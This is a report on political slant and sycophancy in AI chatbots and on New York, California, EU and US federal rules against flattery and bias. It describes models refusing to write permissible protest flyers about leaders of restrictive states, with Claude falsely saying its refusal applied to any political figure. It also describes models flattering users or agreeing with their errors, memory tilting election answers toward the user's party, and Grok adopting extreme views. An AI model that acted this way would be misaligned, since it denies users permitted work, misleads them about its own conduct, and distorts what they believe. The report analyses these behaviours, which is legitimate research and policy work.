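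OpenAI left web search out of its bias test because search involves separate systems. That is a serious omission for elections, because a model's training ends long before polling day and anything current has to come from pages it finds, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*. Those pages can be partisan even when the chatbot's tone is neutral. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots. About 48 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

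Memory can reintroduce sycophancy. Researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions from their own accounts in the days before the 2026 midterms, with memory on and with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only two of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. The answers differed mainly in emphasis, which a user who saw only one version could not notice.

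### Models as judges

Both companies use their own models as graders. In Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall objects that a model may not recognise a bias it shares, and that models' verdicts often differ from those of real Americans. Hall adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company that marks its own exam. (Hall advises Meta on unrelated matters.)

Anthropic's best reply is that the choice of grader didn't matter much. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. But two models that learned from much the same text could agree because they make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified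 19.2 percent of "Far Left" content and only 2.0 percent of "Far Right" content.

That weakness probably matters less for Anthropic's test than for OpenAI's. Anthropic's grader compares two essays, so it can identify the less thorough one without having to locate the political centre. OpenAI's grader gets a single answer and has to judge what a fair one would have included. Using human judges doesn't remove the difficulty, since Republicans in Hall's survey saw more slant than Democrats did in the same answers. The Princeton team made a sensible compromise by using judges from two rival companies and not telling them which answers had used memory.

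Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with a judge they trust more.

### What moves companies?

Fear of losing customers should push companies to make their assistants politically neutral. In Hall's research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people trusted the answers more and said they were more likely to use the model. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans. If a sentence or two of instructions pleases both parties, it is odd that any company selling nationwide hasn't used them.

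One explanation is that the raters were judging answers to a researcher's questions. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people who discussed their own views with a chatbot preferred to have those views confirmed. A company that watches its customers' reactions may therefore see less demand for neutrality than Hall's survey suggests.

Companies have also faced accusations of building "woke AI". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, counted 20 left-wing sources and three right-of-centre ones in the answers of five chatbots. It classed PBS, Politico and the Washington Post as left-wing, so the count would persuade few people who don't already agree. The group also repeated an attack on Anthropic by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, for hiring former members of the Biden administration's AI team. This kind of criticism is more threatening when it comes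 from a large customer such as the federal government.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests in October and November 2025, a few months after the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors. Hall thinks pressure from policymakers and the public prompted them. That pressure may explain the timing, but Anthropic says it has trained its models on traits such as discussing politics without taking strong partisan stances since early 2024, and it had reported on political bias with each model since February 2025. The White House order can't have started that work. Staff conviction or a wish to sell to both parties might have, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

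There is less evidence that the pressure changed the answers. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted noticeably with the politics of Washington. The Post's later audit found that every model still leaned left, though Gemini only slightly. Nobody outside the companies appears to have run the same test on the same products before and after the order, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. The clearest result so far is that companies now measure slant and publish some of their findings.

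### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk has promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to woke chatbots and promised to make it politically neutral. He has also intervened in its answers more openly than any other owner. Hall writes that Musk pushed through hasty changes that led Grok to embrace the name "MechaHitler" and adopt a range of extreme views. This happened in July 2025, two months after the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball.

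The changes didn't even move Grok reliably to the right. Later that summer, Americans in Hall's survey judged it the most left-leaning of the major models. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their outputs. Gab, a right-wing social network, seems to have had the same trouble with Arya, a chatbot it says is built on "conservative principles". In the Post's audit, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

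Musk's company seems to have produced an assistant whose slant varies by topic. In the same audit, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments 40 percent of the time, but on trans rights it gave only right-leaning ones, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that topic, which is reasonable, though the inference rests on Grok's answers and not on evidence from inside the company. In the Swedish study, Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. Begeek also reports that the Convovo team found extra, hidden instructions in some of its requests to Grok, but this doesn't establish that the instructions caused the Republican picks.

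A test that reports only an average can miss a patchwork like this. If an assistant leaned left on ten topics and equally far right on ten others, its average slant would be zero even though every answer was slanted. Testers need to report results by topic and look most closely at the topics the assistant's owner cares about.

The promise of truth-seeking has not made Grok more accurate either. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes Forum AI's test of four chatbots. Across all four, nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error, compared with almost 52 percent of Grok's.

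### Leaders whom models won't criticise

Public pressure in a democracy at least pushes companies to treat both sides alike. Restrictive governments want companies to favor the government's side, and some models behave as if those governments had succeeded. The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported in July that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against China's leader or the king of Thailand.

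*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test by the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about speech. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the others. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where no law punishing such criticism applied.

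| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic had warned that the test mostly covered American politics, and the contrast shows how much that limitation matters.

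Some of the refusals were also untruthful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president and said its refusal "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it had produced flyers against Trump and King Charles every time the Board asked. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king to a user who wasn't in Thailand.

The Board couldn't determine the cause, and it would be a mistake to assume that governments had asked for the refusals. Google's two models behaved very differently, which a company-wide concession to foreign rulers would not easily explain. Models may also refuse because a flyer could get a protester in Bangkok arrested, and they did refuse flyers more often than limericks. But caution about local law doesn't explain the refusals for Taiwan, which is free and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

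The most likely route is indirect. Laws that punish criticism make it rarer and more dangerous. A model that learns from the resulting text, and is rewarded in training for caution, may pick up the restriction without anyone intending it. If so, a government can influence assistants abroad without contacting any company. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts this documented problem with the more speculative worry that companies secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons. That worry is behind a proposal by the US Federal Trade Commission.

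When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, so they were not simply friendly to the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive governments, often because protesters would be in danger. They still would not have helped someone in Australia write a flyer.

### Written standards

A company can constrain itself a little by publishing how its models should behave. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty, supporting people's agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what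 the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant that did both would be close to impartial.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec probably won't change political answers much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The new version adds an explanation of how the model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants. That is useful when Luis asks for a recipe, but the Princeton audit suggests that knowing his preferences can also tilt an answer about an election.

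Written rules matter most when a company tests whether its models follow them and acts on the results. OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery in April 2025, but the company released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o without testing for flattery. OpenAI and Anthropic now test for political bias, but neither company promises, in its account of its test, to hold back a model that scores badly.

### Fairness and a reputation for it

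A company can make its assistant seem fairer by changing only what users notice. In Hall's research, the answers that people found more neutral used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. An assistant could learn to use those words while still citing studies selectively. Since users seldom check what an assistant leaves out, its reputation might improve as much as if it had become fairer.

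Refusals can have a similar effect. The ChatGPT and Grok apps decline to say whom to vote for, which is probably the first thing a journalist would ask them. The underlying models chose opposite parties when they were given a search tool and told to decide. Declining is a defensible policy for a consumer app, but the public can't learn from a refusal which sources the assistant will choose when someone asks about a candidate's record.

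Gemini has the best reputation for neutrality and does well on nearly every measure of slant. But aiming for neutrality can go wrong. In February 2024, when a user asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini said it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. In the Post's audit two years later, Gemini presented both sides 93 percent of the time, and it was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer new territory. The audit counted that as balance, but whether it was good judgement depends on how Gemini weighed the argument.

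An assistant can also be fair and still seem biased. If the evidence on a question clearly favoured one party, a truthful answer would look slanted to the other party's supporters, and a company that trained on users' ratings would learn to soften it. Hall and his colleagues plan to study whether people perceive even plain statements of fact as biased. If they do, a company could lose customers by telling Luis accurately what happened to restaurant jobs, and improve its ratings by telling him the issue is complex.

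## Can the law forbid flattery and manipulative design?

Neither customers nor critics reliably stop companies from flattering users, and several governments have turned to the law. New York has gone furthest, with a law that forbids AI assistants to flatter anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Teenagers there will probably get less gushing praise, but the law is less likely to stop assistants from agreeing with them when they are wrong. Few rules in America or Europe protect adults from either behaviour.

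### What New York banned

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Despite its name, it covers almost any general-purpose assistant, because it applies to every generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts customer-service bots and tools for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if they can't discuss other topics, so ChatGPT doesn't qualify.

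Several of the bans concern grave harms, such as encouraging suicide or producing sexual content, but others cover ordinary conversation. With a minor, an assistant may not "engage in flattery or sycophancy", present an output as its own opinion, imply that it has a relationship with the user, or bring up the user's emotions unprompted. It also may not use personal or health information that the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The one ban that mentions engagement applies only when an assistant pursues it at the expense of its safety guardrails.

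The flattery ban was originally narrower. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have banned flattery or sycophancy only when an assistant put it above the user's safety. The legislature removed that condition, so the state doesn't have to show that the flattery endangered anyone. It also dropped a right for injured people to sue and a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I". Neither version defines flattery or sycophancy.

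Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A court can order a company to stop, to give up its profits, to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on them, and to pay up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify what counts as one violation. Suppose an assistant gives New York's teenagers a million replies a day and flatters them in one of every thousand. If each flattering reply counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day. The company could argue that the law bans "design features" and that an occasional lapse isn't one, but the ban covers features that produce such an output "at any point" in an interaction.

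A company can avoid these bans for adults by checking their ages. Until the attorney general issues rules for these checks, it can't take a user's word that he is an adult. It also has to offer more than one method of checking, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps him anonymous. Luis therefore has the law's protection until he proves he is an adult. Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that a company could instead remove the features for all its New York users.

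### Three replies to an essay

Suppose Dana's 16-year-old daughter, Maya, asks an assistant to comment on her school essay, which argues for a higher minimum wage. The essay is well organised, but it falsely claims that no study has ever found job losses.

| Reply | Is it flattery? | Is it sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| **Encouragement.** Your opening is clear and the interview works well. One claim is wrong, though, because a study of Minneapolis and Saint Paul did find job losses. | Probably not, if the praise is deserved | No |
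| **Inflated praise.** This is brilliant! You explain economics better than most professors. One tiny fix: a study of Minneapolis and Saint Paul did find job losses. | Yes | In tone only |
| **Agreement with the error.** The structure is sound. You are right that no study has found job losses, and that point could come earlier. | No | Yes, if the model's own evidence pointed the other way |

The first reply should be lawful, but the law has no word like "excessive" to mark where encouragement stops. If the reply began "I think your opening is clear", it would also commit a separate violation by presenting an output as the assistant's opinion. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from New York's main business lobby, gave nearly the same example, of a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer."

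The second reply would be the easiest to prosecute because its flattery is obvious. But it corrected Maya's mistake, so it did her less harm than the third.

To prove that the third reply was sycophantic, the attorney general would need to know what the model would have told someone else. Investigators could ask it whether any study has found job losses, without showing it the essay. If it answered yes, but kept endorsing the claim whenever a student made it, that would be good evidence. If it answered no, the model would simply be wrong, and the law doesn't forbid mistakes. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so investigators would have to repeat the test many times, which a state office can do. But Maya and her mother see only one reply, so they would have little reason to complain on the website that the law requires the attorney general to run.

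Expert witnesses may not settle such cases. Ye and colleagues surveyed researchers who disagreed so much about which behaviours are sycophantic that each side could probably find a qualified witness to support it. The researchers' average ratings were much more stable, so the attorney general could have a large panel rate sample replies and publish the results as guidance.

The penalties also cover flattery but not unfair criticism, so an assistant that told Maya her good essay was dull would break no rule. A company that fears $25,000 fines and can't tell where flattery begins may make its assistant colder to teenagers than their work justifies.

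### Opinions and memory

The ban on opinions covers only answers framed as the assistant's own view. An assistant may not tell Maya "I think the city should raise the minimum wage", even if she asks what it thinks. But it may tell her "The city should raise the minimum wage", which has the same slant and sounds more like a fact. A company could comply by setting out the best case for each side, which would make the assistant more even-handed. It could also comply by deleting "I think", which would remove a useful sign that Maya was reading a judgement.

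The limit on memory may do more against sycophancy than the explicit ban on it, because the models in Meta's tests inappropriately agreed with users more often when they had profiles of them. Suppose Maya mentioned last week that she and her mother were campaigning for a higher wage. If her politics count as "matters personal to the user", the assistant couldn't use that when she asks a neutral question today. The limit doesn't help with the essay, because the essay itself states her opinion. It would also prevent an AI tutor from remembering that she panics before exams.

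### The argument over New York's law

Supporters had to explain why a law about companionship should cover assistants built for work and homework. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argues in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companion chatbots, and that both can do the same kinds of harm. A teenager who starts with homework and then moves on to personal matters is more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. The group also cites a survey in which nearly three quarters of teenagers had used AI companions, and a third found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. Popular AI notes that the survey measured use and didn't test whether the chatbots caused harm.

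Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, also pointed to the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family blames ChatGPT. The final votes were unanimous. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, contrasted the result with those in other states, where it said the industry had killed or gutted similar bills.

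The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Hochul for a veto. CCIA (2026) argued that companies couldn't tell in advance whether they were complying, and that the bans would "effectively eliminate" adaptive tutoring, creative writing and some special education tools. It also warned that teenagers would move to foreign chatbots beyond the reach of American law. It wanted the age limit lowered from 18 to 13, as in the federal children's privacy law. Its letter quoted the January wording of the flattery ban, which the legislature had already replaced with the broader one.

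The Business Council also wrote its memo before some of the changes, and it criticized the ban on "I" and the private lawsuits that lawmakers later removed. Its complaint about schools still applies, because the final law has no exemption for education. The council argues that poorer students would suffer most if companies withdrew their tools, since these students may use AI in place of a private tutor.

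The warning about tutoring seems exaggerated as far as flattery goes, because a tutor can encourage Maya and adapt to her level without calling her brilliant. It is more convincing about memory, because a tutor that may have to forget personal matters overnight can't adapt to them. The complaint about vagueness is also sound, and it doesn't come only from businesses. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

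Both business groups also wanted New York to wait for results from its earlier law on AI companions, in force since November 2025. That law requires protocols for users in crisis and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). The state would have learned little about flattery from those results, because the law doesn't regulate it.

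### California's assessments and audits

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California's approach is the main alternative to New York's. It began with a 2025 law on companion chatbots, which the law defines as systems capable of meeting "a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, tell users who might be misled that the chatbot isn't human, and remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours.

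On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more demanding law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. Earlier in the year OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, and after they dropped it, lawmakers built on its framework for the law. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4.

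The table compares New York's law with the statute as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | New York | California's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 for most duties |
| Flattery | Any "flattery or sycophancy" | "Excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
| What the company must do | Not provide it | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
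| The assistant's opinions | Banned | No rule |
| Memory of earlier conversations | No use of personal or health matters | Off unless a parent turns it on, with exceptions from age 16 |
| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Independent audit | None | By 2029, then every two years |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and families for actual harm |
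| Highest penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

California's wording handles the first two replies to Maya better. It allows the encouragement, because her good opening deserves some praise, but forbids the comparison to a professor as disproportionate. A company that took reasonable measures also wouldn't be fined if one reply in a thousand broke the rule. But the clause doesn't cover the third reply, which contains little or no praise.

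An earlier draft, dated 25 June, would have banned sycophancy extreme enough to impair the user's autonomy or choices. It called a chatbot sycophantic if it validated a user's "preferences or desires" mainly to optimise engagement, or with that as the main effect. A company's own A/B tests could then have been evidence against it, since they show whether a more validating version makes users return more often. Even this draft might not have covered Maya's essay, because a false belief about research is neither a preference nor a desire.

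The final law deals with engagement more directly. The assistant may not discourage breaks or suggest that a child needs to come back often, and the company has to turn off push notifications. The time limits also reduce the incentive to keep a child engaged, because after two hours the child's attention can't earn the company anything more that day. Companies may still show ads based on what a child expresses interest in buying during a session, but may not use personal information from the chat to target the child.

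Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must also assess the risks to children and document what it has done about them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, released without a test for sycophancy, is the kind of change that would probably have required such an assessment. Under the new law, a company releasing a similar update would have to explain to an auditor how it knew that its measures against flattery worked.

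The assessment covers a narrower set of harms: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. It does not cover a teenager becoming too sure of her political views. The company must publish a summary of the audit report, but the full report stays confidential. Firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032.

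Adults may benefit from California's law by accident, as in New York, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to give everyone the children's protections. But California lets companies rely on an age signal from the user's device or app store, which is so easy that few are likely to protect everyone instead.

### Can existing consumer law reach adults?

State consumer-protection laws forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, whatever the customer's age. In December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 states and territories wrote to several large AI developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Assembly committee quotes the letter as calling these outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that impair people's ability to choose freely. The attorneys general also warned about chatbots that validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive action. OpenAI had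 described its own April update in nearly the same terms.

The letter created no new duty, and a court might not accept the comparison. A company designs a typical dark pattern, such as a hidden cancel button, and can remove it, but flattery can emerge from training without anyone choosing it. Still, a company makes a choice if it learns of the problem and keeps the model because users return more often.

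In October 2026 at least eight states sued OpenAI. According to Levy, they accuse it of breaking consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) describes two of the complaints. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT feeds users' paranoia, gives unsafe medical advice, and coaches people in suicide and in violence against others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida has also sued the company separately.

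The eight states filed only in mid-October, so their claims are still allegations. The claims about paranoia and secrecy come closest to sycophancy, because an assistant that endorses a user's suspicions can make him more certain and more isolated. But these claims concern severe harm, where a state can point to an injured person. A state would find it much harder to show that ChatGPT deceived Luis by mentioning the studies he liked.

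The suits could matter even if the states lose some of them. A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, such as any tests of how flattery affects return visits, and some may become public at trial. If the documents showed that OpenAI selected its models for something other than what it had promised users, the states would have a far stronger claim of deception than they could make from the tone of a reply.

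### The European Union

Europe's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

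The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how high that threshold is. The chatbot that hid its promotion changed people's decisions by deceiving them, but buying the wrong novel isn't significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded a patient to stop taking necessary medicine could meet all the conditions. One that agreed with Luis about the minimum wage would probably not meet the harm condition, even if he became much more certain of his view.

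In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets the word "purposefully" broadly, so a company is not necessarily excused for flattery it didn't intend. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without its developer meaning it to, for example because those techniques earn rewards when people rate its answers. Preference training can go wrong in much this way. According to the Act's preamble, however, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

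Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, whether or not the design harms them. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and disseminates it to the public, like a social network or a marketplace. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit that definition well. The ban also concerns the interface, a word that more naturally means buttons and menus than the content of an answer.

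Another part of the same law may be more useful. The Commission can designate search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate and mental well-being. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million such users. These duties protect adults as well as children and could cover a political slant that no individual user would notice. They require a company to manage a risk across its whole service, so they wouldn't give Luis a remedy for a particular answer.

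The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design across consumer services. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, which usually takes well over a year. The Act therefore places no duties on assistants as of December 2026.

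### The adult whom an assistant agrees with

Suppose Luis has proved his age, pays for his assistant, and has discussed politics with it for three years. It never praises him, but it tends to mention the studies that support him. New York's law no longer covers him. California's law requires crisis protocols, and a notice if he might mistake the assistant for a person. The AI Act would forbid the assistant's selectiveness only if it involved significant harm, and a consumer-protection suit would require proof that the company misled him or treated him unfairly. None of these rules clearly requires the assistant to mention the other studies.

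Lawmakers have reasons not to ban assistants from flattering adults. Adults can choose what to read, and in the United States constitutional protection of speech limits how a state can regulate an assistant's answers. The evidence of harm to a typical adult is also weak, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A ban might well do more harm than good.

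But that argument doesn't fully explain why the laws cover teenagers. To show that sycophancy does harm, the California Assembly committee relied on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants were adults, and it stressed that the danger wasn't limited to vulnerable people. Yet the final law protected only children, for whom there is less direct evidence about flattery. The case for protecting them depends more on the deaths, and on the reasonable belief that a 16-year-old is easier to influence than an adult.

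The new laws may still change what adults get. To comply, companies will need tests for flattery and a version of the assistant that passes them. A company that has built that version for Maya could offer it to Luis at almost no extra cost, and he might prefer it. But it would be trained to avoid the kind of flattery that regulators can see, and it might still choose which studies to cite to suit him.

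## Can a government require accuracy or political neutrality?

Beyond banning flattery and manipulation, a government could refuse to buy slanted assistants for its own staff, sue companies that mislead customers about how their assistants work, or order companies to give accurate or balanced answers. The US government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, some power to act against deception, and very little power over what private companies say. The Trump administration has set conditions on the AI it buys. It has also proposed a new use of deception law, which critics regard as disguised control of speech.

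### The government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

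Taken alone, those principles come close to describing an impartial assistant, but the order's examples of bias all come from the left. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two digital-rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says the order lists as objectionable "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these raise factual questions. Psychologists study whether people have unconscious biases, for instance, and a truthful model should report their findings, including their doubts about the tests. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject.

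The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the purchasing guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to adopt it. A vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its limitations, help for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask how the company trained and instructed the model, how the model did on bias tests, and whether a reseller has changed it. A vendor that doesn't fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

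The guidance sets no pass mark for neutrality, so vendors mainly have to produce documents. The order also lets a vendor comply by disclosing its system prompt (the model's standing instructions). Disclosure would reveal a hidden instruction to favour one party, but not a slant the model learned in training.

There is little sign that the order has changed products, though no outsider seems to have compared them before and after it. By the end of September 2025, the government's purchasing agency had arranged for other agencies to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a dollar or less per agency. Outsiders who tested those four assistants found large differences in slant, so the principles evidently didn't limit agencies' choices much in their first months. A company could also satisfy an agency by giving it a version with special instructions, without changing the answers Dana and Luis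 get.

The government has a strong legal case for setting conditions on the AI models it buys. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the EFF, who oppose the administration's other plans, accept that the order may well be permissible for those models. But in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that while the government can attach conditions to a programme it funds, it can't use the money to control what recipients say outside it. An agency can therefore insist on a neutral assistant for its staff, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to buy one because the company's consumer chatbot leaned left.

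### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that would affect the consumer's decisions. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed to apply that test to the hidden aims of AI systems. The FTC (2026) asked the public for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Its argument has six steps:

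1. Companies advertise their assistants as accurate. As PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports, the FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It infers an unspoken promise to give the best answer that the technology and the company's resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on that promise. The law firm Steptoe quotes the FTC's claim that people accept answers without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time".
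3. A company breaks the promise if it secretly steers answers toward a goal that users neither asked for nor would expect. The examples in Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) include bending factual answers to fit an ideology and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.
4. This is likely to be deception, whatever the company's reason. Obeying a state law is no excuse.
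5. A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the more surprising the goal, the more prominent the notice has to be.
6. If a state law requires a company to deceive its customers, Section 5 overrides that law.

The FTC leaves out hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. It also does not object to blocking illegal content or assistance with cyberattacks.

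Suppose a company secretly instructs its assistant to leave out every study that found job losses from a higher minimum wage. The FTC could sue the company for misleading users about the product. But if the company announced in every conversation that its assistant favours higher minimum wages, it could keep leaving those studies out. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to the previous FTC chair, stresses this point in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. He reads the proposal as a rule about companies' claims about their models, not about the models' answers.

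The FTC doesn't appear to have finalized the proposal. The official record, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after the comment period closed. Even a final version wouldn't bind companies, because a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes. It would warn companies which lawsuits to expect, and the courts would decide whether the FTC's legal theory was right.

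### Have companies promised neutrality?

The FTC's theory depends on a promise that most companies never made explicitly. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on an assistant for important decisions deserve to know if it serves some other aim. But he argues that the FTC has skipped the evidence its own rules require. The agency usually treats slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, vague praise that no sensible customer takes literally. If the FTC thinks people hear a specific promise in these slogans, Sayyed argues, it should prove this for each company with surveys or other consumer testing.

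The 90 percent figure doesn't fill the gap. It comes from a Forbes column whose headline is about the share of users who don't check answers, not the share of answers that go unchecked. Even if nobody checked anything, that would show only that people rely on assistants. They might still expect a company to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The FTC concedes that assistants pursue several goals at once and that people often expect this, but it gives no clear way to tell an acceptable hidden goal from a deceptive one.

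The evidence that companies secretly distort facts for ideological reasons is thin too. Sayyed traces it to a single news story about an employee's remarks. Fentonmiller (2026) complains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the FTC hasn't identified one false advertisement or deceived consumer.

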